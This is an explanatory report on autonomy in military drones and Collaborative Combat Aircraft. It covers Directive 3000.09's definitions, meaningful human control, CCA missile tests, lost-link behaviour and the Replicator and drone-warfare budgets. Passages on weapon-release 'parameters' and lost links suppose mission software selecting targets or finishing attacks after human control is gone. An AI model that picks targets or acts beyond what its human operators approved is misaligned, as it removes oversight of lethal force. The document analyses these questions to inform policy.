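# Autonomy in military drones and Collaborative Combat Aircraft: human control, targeting errors, civilian harm and friendly fire

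## What the systems are and what human control means

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. For most of the history of armed drones, people flew them from a ground station over a radio link. Autonomy in this field means that software takes over part of that work, such as holding the aircraft steady, following a route, searching a valley, recognising a truck or steering into it. Armed forces have automated these tasks piecemeal and in no fixed order, so "autonomous drone" covers both an unarmed aircraft that lands by itself and a munition that selects and destroys a target without further human input.

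Flying an aircraft is separate from choosing what it attacks. A pilot can hand over all of the flying and still choose the target, but a crew that launches a radar-hunting weapon hands over both the flying and the choice of target.

### Four kinds of system

The most familiar military drones are remotely piloted. The American MQ-9 Reaper has a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator, who fly it by satellite link, watch its video and fire its missiles. Most of the small first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine are also remotely piloted, but with far cheaper parts. A soldier wearing video goggles steers the aircraft by hand until impact.

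Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The first two types are the FQ-42A, from General Atomics, and the FQ-44A, from Anduril; the prototypes carry the prefix YFQ. A pilot in a nearby fighter gives a CCA an order, such as a sector to search, and software turns the order into manoeuvres, so nobody steers the jet manually. Flight autonomy software keeps the jet flying safely, and mission autonomy software carries out the tactical order.

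A loitering munition is an expendable drone that waits over an area and attacks by crashing into its target. In versions with terminal guidance, the operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and onboard software then steers the weapon over the last part of its flight. This lets the munition finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link after it has locked on to the target.

The fourth kind, which is decades old, searches an area for a class of target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the Israeli Harpy as its example. In autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours until its receiver picks up emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. It does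 this with conventional software, without machine learning, and its manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon. The Harpy is also built as a loitering munition, but people choose the region and the library rather than the particular radar it attacks.

### The steps of a strike

US doctrine divides a strike into six steps. *Find* means detecting something that may be a target. *Fix* means establishing what and where it is. *Track* means following it as it moves. *Target* means deciding whether to attack and with what, which includes checking for civilians and friendly forces and getting approval. *Engage* means releasing the weapon and guiding it to the target. *Assess* means looking at the result and deciding whether to strike again. The table shows who or what usually performs each step, though this varies between products.

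| Step | Remotely piloted drone | CCA | Loitering munition with terminal guidance | Area-search weapon (Harpy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, on video | Software, in the sector the pilot orders | Operator, on video | Software |
| Fix | Crew | Software, with the pilot checking | Operator | Software |
| Track | Crew, often with an automatic tracker | Software | Software, once the operator has marked the target | Software |
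| Target | Crew and commander | Pilot or another person with authority to release weapons | Operator | Software, within limits that people set before launch |
| Engage | Crew | Software, after approval | Software | Software |
| Assess | Crew | Pilot, from the aircraft's sensors | Operator, through another drone or sensor | People, through another drone or sensor |

The CCA column assumes that a person keeps the decision to fire. That depends on software settings and orders as much as on the airframe. If a person did not keep that decision, the entry in the column's fourth row would be much closer to the Harpy's.

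People commonly classify weapons by the human's role in this sequence. With a person *in the loop*, each attack needs that person's approval. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon proceeds by itself while somebody watches who can stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a weapon with a person in the loop does not attack, while one with a person on the loop goes ahead.

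The "loop" shorthand is useful but rough, because an operator's control can change during a single attack. An operator who marks a tank for a loitering munition is in the loop at that moment. If the radio link then fails, the operator is out of the loop for the final dive and cannot call the weapon back if a bus pulls up beside the tank.

### What Directive 3000.09 defines and requires

American policy does not use the loop vocabulary at all. It rests on the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. (The department, or the Pentagon for short, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

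In the directive's glossary, the U.S. Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon is therefore still autonomous when a person is supervising it ("on the loop"). A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

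A weapon system counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Software may detect and identify potential targets, present them to the operator, rank the ones the operator chooses, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. In the extreme case, the only human contribution to a strike is deciding whether to engage an object that software found, labelled and displayed.

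Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group that an operator can select, but a model of tank is not. An operator who marks three vehicles on a road has therefore selected targets. If the operator instead sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a given type in a valley, the operator has not selected targets in the directive's sense, and the weapon is autonomous. The Harpy is also autonomous by this definition, because its library of radar signals describes a class of targets.

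Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. A "fire and forget" missile, whose seeker finds the target only after launch, qualifies if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile does not qualify if crews fire it into an area where any vehicle might be present.

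CSIS stresses that the threshold concerns only target selection and engagement. A CCA is not an autonomous weapon just because it takes off, holds formation and evades a missile by itself. However, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous under the directive's rules on which weapons need approval from senior officials.

The British Ministry of Defence once used a narrower definition, according to Lundgren and Wood (2026) in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood treat the American definition as the standard one, close to those of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. They find it very broad because it covers anti-radar missiles, missile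 interceptors and even landmines, which the directive itself excludes from its scope. The American definition may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions without rebuilding them.

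The directive's central requirement is that these weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over ...". It does not require a person to approve every attack, although people often think it does, and senior officers have made the same mistake. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, held that a human must authorise lethal force against people, and thought this was consistent with policy. Allen, writing about the 2012 text, replied that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a rule. The 2023 text doesn't contain one either. It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that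 it does nothing to curb their spread.

A commander may therefore exercise this judgment early, by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target before launching a weapon that selects and engages targets itself. The glossary does not define "appropriate", but other passages partly explain it. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The controls must make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

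All of this is meant to prevent what the U.S. Department of Defense calls an *unintended engagement*, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department aims to reduce the risk of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. In the glossary, it expressly rejects minimising risk by never engaging anything. That is reasonable for an armed force, but somebody must still decide what error rate is acceptable, and the directive gives no number.

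### The law of armed conflict and meaningful human control

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. Three duties in that law bear on nearly every targeting decision. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm an attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

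These duties bind people, and a weapon can make them easier or harder to fulfil. A Harpy's receiver can detect that a radar is switched on, but not that there is a clinic next door. The people who choose the region and flight time have to make any judgment about the clinic before launch, and that judgment has to hold for up to nine hours.

Campaigners and many diplomats have wanted a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgment, and they settled on *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British advocacy group, uses the phrase to mean that humans and not computers should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. The phrase caught on before anyone had worked out what it required of engineers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a theory of it, starting from the philosophy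 of moral responsibility.

On one account of human control, having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence the parts of the process that matter. Someone with real options may still lack the mental capacity to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility generally requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so a court could not hold an operator responsible merely because the rules name that person as responsible. On this account, human control instead requires that two conditions both be met.

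The first condition, *tracking*, requires the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is counterfactual: the system would register children if they were at the target, would report none if there were none, and in either case would change its behaviour as the humans' reasons required. A system can score well on familiar examples without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

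The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. Nobody is in control if, for example, the programmers know exactly where the recognition software fails but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the software for lack of training. This is true even if everyone acts in good faith.

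Unlike the philosopher Peter Asaro and others, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand a human decision shortly before each attack. Like Mark Roorda, they think control can work at a distance and in advance. Roorda thinks that proper NATO targeting procedures can suffice, but they doubt that procedures alone make commanders understand what they are launching, given how much there is to understand: how the weapon will perform in that particular battlespace, whether the enemy can tamper with it, and whether the staff could shut it down at once. Control in their sense also does not rule out wrongdoing, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both of their conditions and is plainly guilty.

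They concluded that no robot in 2018 could start attacks unsupervised in a cluttered, changing environment and remain under meaningful human control. They left open the possibility that later systems might, given better technology, better institutions and the right restrictions on use. Such restrictions deserve more attention than they usually get. In their discussion of self-driving cars, they note that a car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control on a road without cyclists. By the same reasoning, a radar-hunting weapon may be under control over open sea even if it would not be over a city.

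The American standard looks looser than this account and more practical. The directive requires a design that permits judgment, and it designates officials to decide whether a given weapon meets the standard. The philosophical test is whether judgment really governs the outcome, which is a better test but much harder to apply when buying weapons. If an operator approves forty targets an hour from a list made by software, the system may be an acceptable semi-autonomous system under the directive and still fail on tracking, tracing or both.

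One difficulty with the philosophical account is that relevant reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single course of action, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. It is then unclear what a system that tracks those reasons should do. Proportionality looks like such a case, because it weighs civilian deaths against military advantage and the two have no common unit. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object from the military side that the idea of control presumes low machine autonomy and close management of every move. They want commanders to treat capable machines more like subordinates, by stating their intent and setting limits on risk. They also note that the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has moved away from "meaningful human control". Its current phrase is "context-appropriate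 human judgement and control", which combines the Pentagon's term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control".

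## How a pilot directs a Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force says that software flies a Collaborative Combat Aircraft and a person decides when it fires. Most of a strike consists of searching for the target, tracking it and manoeuvring into firing range, tasks that fall between flying the aircraft and deciding to fire. How much the person controls therefore depends on how broad an order the aircraft accepts and what information reaches the cockpit.

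### From the cockpit to the control surfaces

In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit for the first time. ExecutiveGov reported that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, which the drone's onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. The Air Force compares the pilot to a quarterback, the American football player who calls the play and relies on teammates to carry out most of it.

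The pilot gives orders to a CCA through a screen. In its fiscal 2026 budget proposal, the Air Force asked for kits that would let F-22s control CCAs. The kits include tablets and cables, according to the proposal text quoted by TWZ. In an earlier test, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for CCAs in trials (Breaking Defense, 2025). An F-22 pilot has no second crew member and must direct the drone while flying the fighter, so the orders have to be brief.

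A radio data link carries the pilot's orders to the drone. In February 2026, an F-22 and an MQ-20 drone flew together at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the orders sent over the link included combat air patrols and simulated engagements, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. On a combat air patrol, an aircraft stays in an assigned area to guard it against enemy aircraft.

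The mission autonomy software on board works out how to carry out the order and sends commands to the flight control system, which moves the control surfaces and keeps the jet on its path. Separate flight autonomy software handles take-offs and landings. General Atomics had flown both at the push of a button on the YFQ-42A by February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

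The US Navy, which is developing its own CCAs, gave a clearer example of such an order in a December 2025 test. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes two BQM-177As, jet-powered target drones, flying over a sea range in California under Shield AI's software. A virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and assigned the drones patrol points to defend. The software produced the drones' response when two simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those points. An order to defend a point leaves a good deal more to software than an order to follow an aircraft. If the drones carried live missiles, it would matter greatly whether "defend" included permission to shoot.

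A person on the ground can give orders too. The Air Force is testing portable control stations, called Command and Control Enclaves, for this purpose. According to Air Force Materiel Command, five vendors took prototypes to an Air National Guard wing in Springfield, Ohio, in August 2026 and tried them in conditions like those at a temporary wartime base.

### One interface for several companies' software

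In February 2026 the Air Force confirmed Collins Aerospace and Shield AI as suppliers of mission software for the jets, which other companies build. It paired Collins's program, Sidekick, with the General Atomics YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's program, Hivemind, with Anduril's YFQ-44A. Until then it had kept the software competition largely secret, saying in 2024 only that five unnamed firms were taking part.

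Both programs connect to their aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that every supplier of mission software must follow. It sets common interfaces between the software and the aircraft, so a company can, in principle, write a program once and install it on any airframe that meets the standard. The Air Force wants this mainly to avoid vendor lock, where only a jet's manufacturer can write its software and the service depends on that company for every upgrade.

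By February, Sidekick had flown on the YFQ-42A, while Hivemind was still in system-level testing on the YFQ-44A and had not yet flown on it. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of buying fighters, as saying the integration "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". His claim went further than the evidence. Two airframes had accepted outside software through the same standard, but the announcements did not describe either program moving from one airframe to the other.

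Because a CCA's mission software is separate from its airframe, a new version can change how the aircraft searches, or how it behaves once a pilot has approved a shot, without any change to the jet itself. Any assurance about what an FQ-44A will or won't do therefore applies only to one version of its software with one set of permissions.

Suppliers describe their products more boldly than the Air Force describes its aircraft. In The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), Shield AI says Hivemind takes the role of a human pilot or operator, so that uncrewed systems can "sense, decide, and act". The company also claims that the software can reroute a jet around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions without direct human intervention. These claims are about the software's general abilities, and the Air Force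 decides which of them to switch on.

### What the tests have shown

The table lists the main tests. The MQ-20 and BQM-177A are stand-ins, not CCAs.

| Date | Aircraft | Who gave the orders | What the aircraft did | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Two BQM-177As | Virtual F/A-18 | Defended assigned patrol points | Simulated aircraft |
| February 2026 | YFQ-42A | Operator on the ground | Carried out commands for over four hours | None reported |
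| February 2026 | MQ-20 | F-22 pilot | Flew patrols and engagement tasks | Simulated |
| July 2026 (announced) | YFQ-44A | Human operator | Fired an AIM-120 missile | Digital |
| October 2026 | YFQ-44A | F-22 pilot | Flew manoeuvres and combat tasks | Simulated |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Human operator | Fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay | Digital |

In February, the YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission. An operator switched Sidekick on from a ground console and sent it a series of commands. General Atomics reported that the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy", but the published accounts don't list the commands or give error figures. The flight showed that an operator's commands could control the aircraft through Sidekick for several hours, but the operator was on the ground and didn't also have to fly a fighter.

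In the spring, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group of operational airmen, flew a series of YFQ-44A sorties at Edwards. The sorties were meant to let the people who will use the aircraft shape its tactics early, according to the US Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. By mid-September the YFQ-44A had also flown alongside F-35s, the main American stealth fighter, Newdick (2026) reported in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*. Anduril was then still working towards a true demonstration of teaming, in which the crewed and uncrewed aircraft carry out a task together.

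On 15 July 2026, the US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* announced the first missile shot by a CCA. A YFQ-44A flying over the Mojave Desert fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that can hit aircraft far beyond a pilot's eyesight. To prepare for the shot, engineers first flew the jet with inert missiles to see how it handled, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and then confirmed in simulation that the jet executed an operator's commands precisely.

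The target was digital, so there was no physical object in the sky. A shot like this can confirm that the command to fire gets through and that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly. It can't show whether the aircraft could use its own sensors to find a real opponent and tell it from an airliner or a friendly fighter. A wrongful shot would usually begin with an error in recognizing the target.

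General Atomics followed with a missile launch from its YFQ-42A in November at the Navy's China Lake range in California, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The YFQ-42A carries missiles inside its body, which keeps its radar signature small, whereas the YFQ-44A carries them under its wings. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) suggests that the internal bay could be an advantage in the most dangerous airspace, and notes that Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from comparable drones. The November shot adds little to what the July one showed about control, since the target was again digital.

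The most demanding trial so far, Emerald Flag, was only beginning in early December. A test wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida leads the exercise, which focuses heavily on networks and command systems. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida to take part. Neither type can refuel in the air, so the trip gave outsiders a first idea of their range. DefenseScoop describes the exercise as a validation of the aircraft, but no results had appeared by 3 December.

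In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the Experimental Operations Unit, explained what he hoped to learn from the exercise. It would be the first live run of a CCA through the whole chain of an engagement, and the first time the aircraft joined older and newer fighters in a combined attack on enemy air power. He expected it to be small, and his questions included basic ones such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" Bartlett also hoped that such exercises would build pilots' trust in the aircraft. Testing the button is a reasonable first step, but pilots should have evidence of what the aircraft does after they press it before they trust the aircraft.

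### Production orders before a choice of software

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish developing their aircraft and to produce them. In February it had expected to choose between the two airframes later in the year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. When it awarded the contracts, it had not announced a missile shot by either type, and no F-22 pilot had yet commanded a YFQ-44A.

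The Air Force hadn't settled on the mission software either. Air Force Materiel Command says the June awards created a competitive marketplace of six vendors for it. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* mentions a continuing competition with three other firms, and the two counts are hard to reconcile. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* quotes Helfrich, by then a brigadier general, as saying on 28 September that "we are getting close to our mission autonomy down select", when a buyer narrows the field of bidders. No announcement of a winner had surfaced by early December.

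A-GRA helps explain this order of events. If the software really is separable from the aircraft, the Air Force can build jets now and choose or replace the software that directs them later. But nobody outside the program can yet judge the finished product, because the software that turns orders into attacks could still change.

The Air Force earlier spoke of 100 to 150 aircraft in Increment 1, the first phase of the program. It now wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 and about 1,000 overall, which could include new designs from a second phase. The first aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade. They are meant to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare, and to act as decoys that draw fire away from crewed fighters.

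F-22 pilots will be the first to direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft in the air. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that the F-22 was the "threshold platform", meaning the minimum it had committed to. AIAA's *USAF Considering Expanding CCA Pairing Capabilities Beyond F-22* (2025) lists the F-16, F-35A and two versions of the F-15 as further candidates. The number of drones per pilot is not settled.

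### What the person who releases the weapon decides

In the July announcement, the US Air Force made its clearest commitment on the use of force. It said that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon remains exclusively with a human operator. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapon programs, praised the tests for showing that CCAs can carry out the sequence of firing a weapon "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

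The two statements are compatible if the decision to attack is separate from the sequence of steps that carries it out. On that reading, a pilot picks out one target aircraft and approves an attack on it. The software then flies the drone into range, passes the target's position to the missile, waits for a good moment and fires. Under Directive 3000.09, that would be a semi-autonomous system.

Whether the pilot or the software selects the target depends on what may count as a parameter. If the pilot's order is "attack this aircraft once it comes within 40 kilometres", the pilot has chosen the target and the distance is a parameter. If the order is "attack any enemy fighter that enters this box in the next ten minutes", the box, the time and the type of aircraft are parameters too. The software would then be selecting the target, which would make the CCA an autonomous weapon system, although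 an official could still argue that a pilot had decided to release the weapon. The plain meaning of the Air Force's promise rules out the second order, but the announcement contains no definition of "parameters" that would formally rule it out.

The quality of a pilot's decision also depends on the information available, and the Air Force did not describe in its July announcement what the person approving a shot sees. The display could show nearly raw sensor data, or a symbol marked "hostile" with a button beside it. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, leaned towards simplicity in December. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes him describing a plan to collect data from many sensors, make sense of it, and present the result to whoever is making lethal decisions. Cropsey thinks those decisions must be largely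 intuitive for someone in combat.

Pilot overload is a reasonable concern, but a simple display moves part of the judgment from the pilot to the software that prepares the picture. If the software mislabels an aircraft, a pilot who sees only the label has no way to catch the mistake.

The announcement also does not specify which aircraft's sensors supply the target information. A CCA flying well ahead of an F-22 may be the only aircraft that can detect the target. The pilot would then be approving an attack based solely on data from the CCA requesting permission to make it. If the F-22's own radar or a third aircraft also detects the target, the pilot can compare two sources, though both may have missed the same thing. Any of these aircraft could supply the result of an electronic check for friendly aircraft.

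The Air Force also did not specify whether one approval can cover several shots. Its wording, a human decision to release "any weapon system", could mean a separate decision for every missile or a single decision for a group. A pilot might mark four fighters in formation and approve an attack on all of them. This would still be semi-autonomous, since the four are a specific target group. But before the software has fired all four missiles, one of the fighters could turn away, or the pilot could learn that one had been misidentified. Whether the pilot can then withdraw approval for the remaining shots is as important as who gave it.

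### Lost links and the pressure to delegate

The Air Force also promises that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". But no radio link is always available, because terrain can block it, equipment can fail, and an enemy has good reason to jam it. How a CCA behaves when it loses the link is a separate design decision, which the July announcement does not describe.

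If the link fails before the pilot has approved an attack, a CCA that follows the stated policy holds its fire. It might fly home, circle at a set point until the link returns, or carry on as a decoy or sensor. The case is harder if the link fails after approval but before launch. The software could treat the approval as expired, in case the pilot has just noticed a change and can no longer report it. It could also finish the attack, since the pilot chose the target. The aircraft would then still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, but the operator could hardly be said to have command and control at that moment.

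If a CCA returns to base whenever it loses contact, the enemy can easily remove it from the battle by jamming its link. If it instead completes attacks that were already approved, jamming is less likely to stop it, but its own side will also find it harder to stop.

Some analysts expect the human role to shrink. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, discussed two pressures toward autonomy in *Army of None* (2018). A weapon that needs a person's approval is slow, and it is useless when it cannot contact that person. An air force that insists on approval may accept those drawbacks in peacetime but reconsider after losing aircraft to an opponent that does not. The directive already permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The Air Force's statement on human control is a policy, and later leaders could change it when the jets are already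 built and a standard exists for loading new software onto them.

On balance, the risk of an enemy jamming its link looks like a strong reason to let a CCA keep flying its mission alone, but a weaker reason to let it choose whom to kill. A CCA takes its orders from a fighter that may be fairly close, and a short link between two aircraft is harder to jam than a long one through a satellite. Much of its work, such as jamming radars or drawing fire, needs no missile, so a CCA that has lost its link and is not allowed to shoot is still useful. Fighter crews also have an interest in keeping the authority to release weapons, since they will fly alongside these jets.

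The pressure from speed is harder to address, because even a perfect link would not reduce it. Cropsey wants the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to run at "light speed" compared with the enemy's, though he also warned against recklessness. He argued for better tools for the person who decides and did not propose handing weapon release to software. But if those tools work and the tempo rises, the pilot may do little more than tap a symbol for each decision, keeping formal authority but exercising much less judgment.

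Earlier experiments had shown that software could handle the flying in fast combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had AI programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, and in 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons, while maintaining that humans would always oversee their use.

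Mock dogfights test how well the software manoeuvres but not whether it can identify an enemy, because the opponent is close, alone and known in advance. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that such dogfights within visual range have become routine and that DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range. The AIM-120 missile is built for that kind of combat, in which the target is a radar track that a person or a machine has to identify before anyone fires.

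## How one operator directs many drones

A pilot who directs one or two Collaborative Combat Aircraft can follow each of them on a screen. The Pentagon also wants thousands of drones, and it can't give each one a crew. The number of drones one person can direct depends on how well the drones coordinate with each other and how many of their actions need that person's approval.

### Replicator and the missing command software

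In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. It kept most of its selections secret but confirmed a few, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and Ghost-X, a small reconnaissance drone.

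The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that June that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands". The two accounts could both be true, since Hegseth was describing progress towards thousands, and the Pentagon has published no count that would show how many systems it had fielded.

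Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* cites Wall Street Journal reporting on the programme's problems: some systems were unreliable, some were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, and some were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The magazine, which belongs to a think tank that favours military restraint, also contrasts the Switchblade's price of well over $100,000 with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. The comparison is a little unfair because the Switchblade flies much further and carries a heavier warhead than a $300 drone.

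The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, a problem that mattered more than any single bad airframe. A manufacturer normally sells a drone with its own control station and radio. If one company's scout finds a target for another company's munition, one person has to watch two screens, or two people have to pass coordinates to each other. A force that buys a thousand drones this way needs hundreds of operators, and their salaries and training use up most of the savings from cheap aircraft.

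The Pentagon hired seven companies to supply autonomy and command software, and an official expected the second batch of purchases to focus on software that lets systems work together. Coordinating them was difficult even with few vehicles. In a test off California in the summer of 2025, a software fault led to a collision between autonomous drone boats. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which was also supplying software to Replicator.

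### The $54.6 billion request

In late 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over the Replicator program. That December, Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* reported that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, insisted Replicator was continuing under its new name and described live exercises and simulations with its drones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the group was working on larger one-way attack drones while a separate program, Drone Dominance, bought small ones.

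In written testimony to the Senate in March, the group's director said that operators and engineers worked side by side and were stress-testing the technology "to define its operational limits" (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). He gave no figures for those limits or for how many drones one operator had managed to direct.

DAWG's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a May 2026 commentary in Defense One, describes this as a shift from buying particular drones to developing software that can run on any cheap airframe. In one early example, Shield AI is to install its Hivemind software, which also flies a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, on a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS.

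Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary defense budget. The White House put the other $53.6 billion into a proposed $350 billion reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, Freedberg (2026) reported in June that Michael had a fallback in mind if the bill failed. The Pentagon could give up some of its most expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones.

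Congress was never enthusiastic about the plan. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG in June and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the armed services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the total is still only about 7 per cent of the request. The Senate committee explained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that manufacturers need steady annual funding before they invest, and that almost a year after the previous reconciliation law passed, the government had committed only half of the law's defense money.

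In July, House Republicans offered $60 billion for all of defense in their own reconciliation framework, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). After the elections, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). In early December the two chambers had still not agreed on overall spending totals, so DAWG's final budget was undecided, but nobody in Congress was offering close to $54.6 billion.

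### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a larger successor, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money, equipment and careers that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the target date as 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command under Owen West, who was running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

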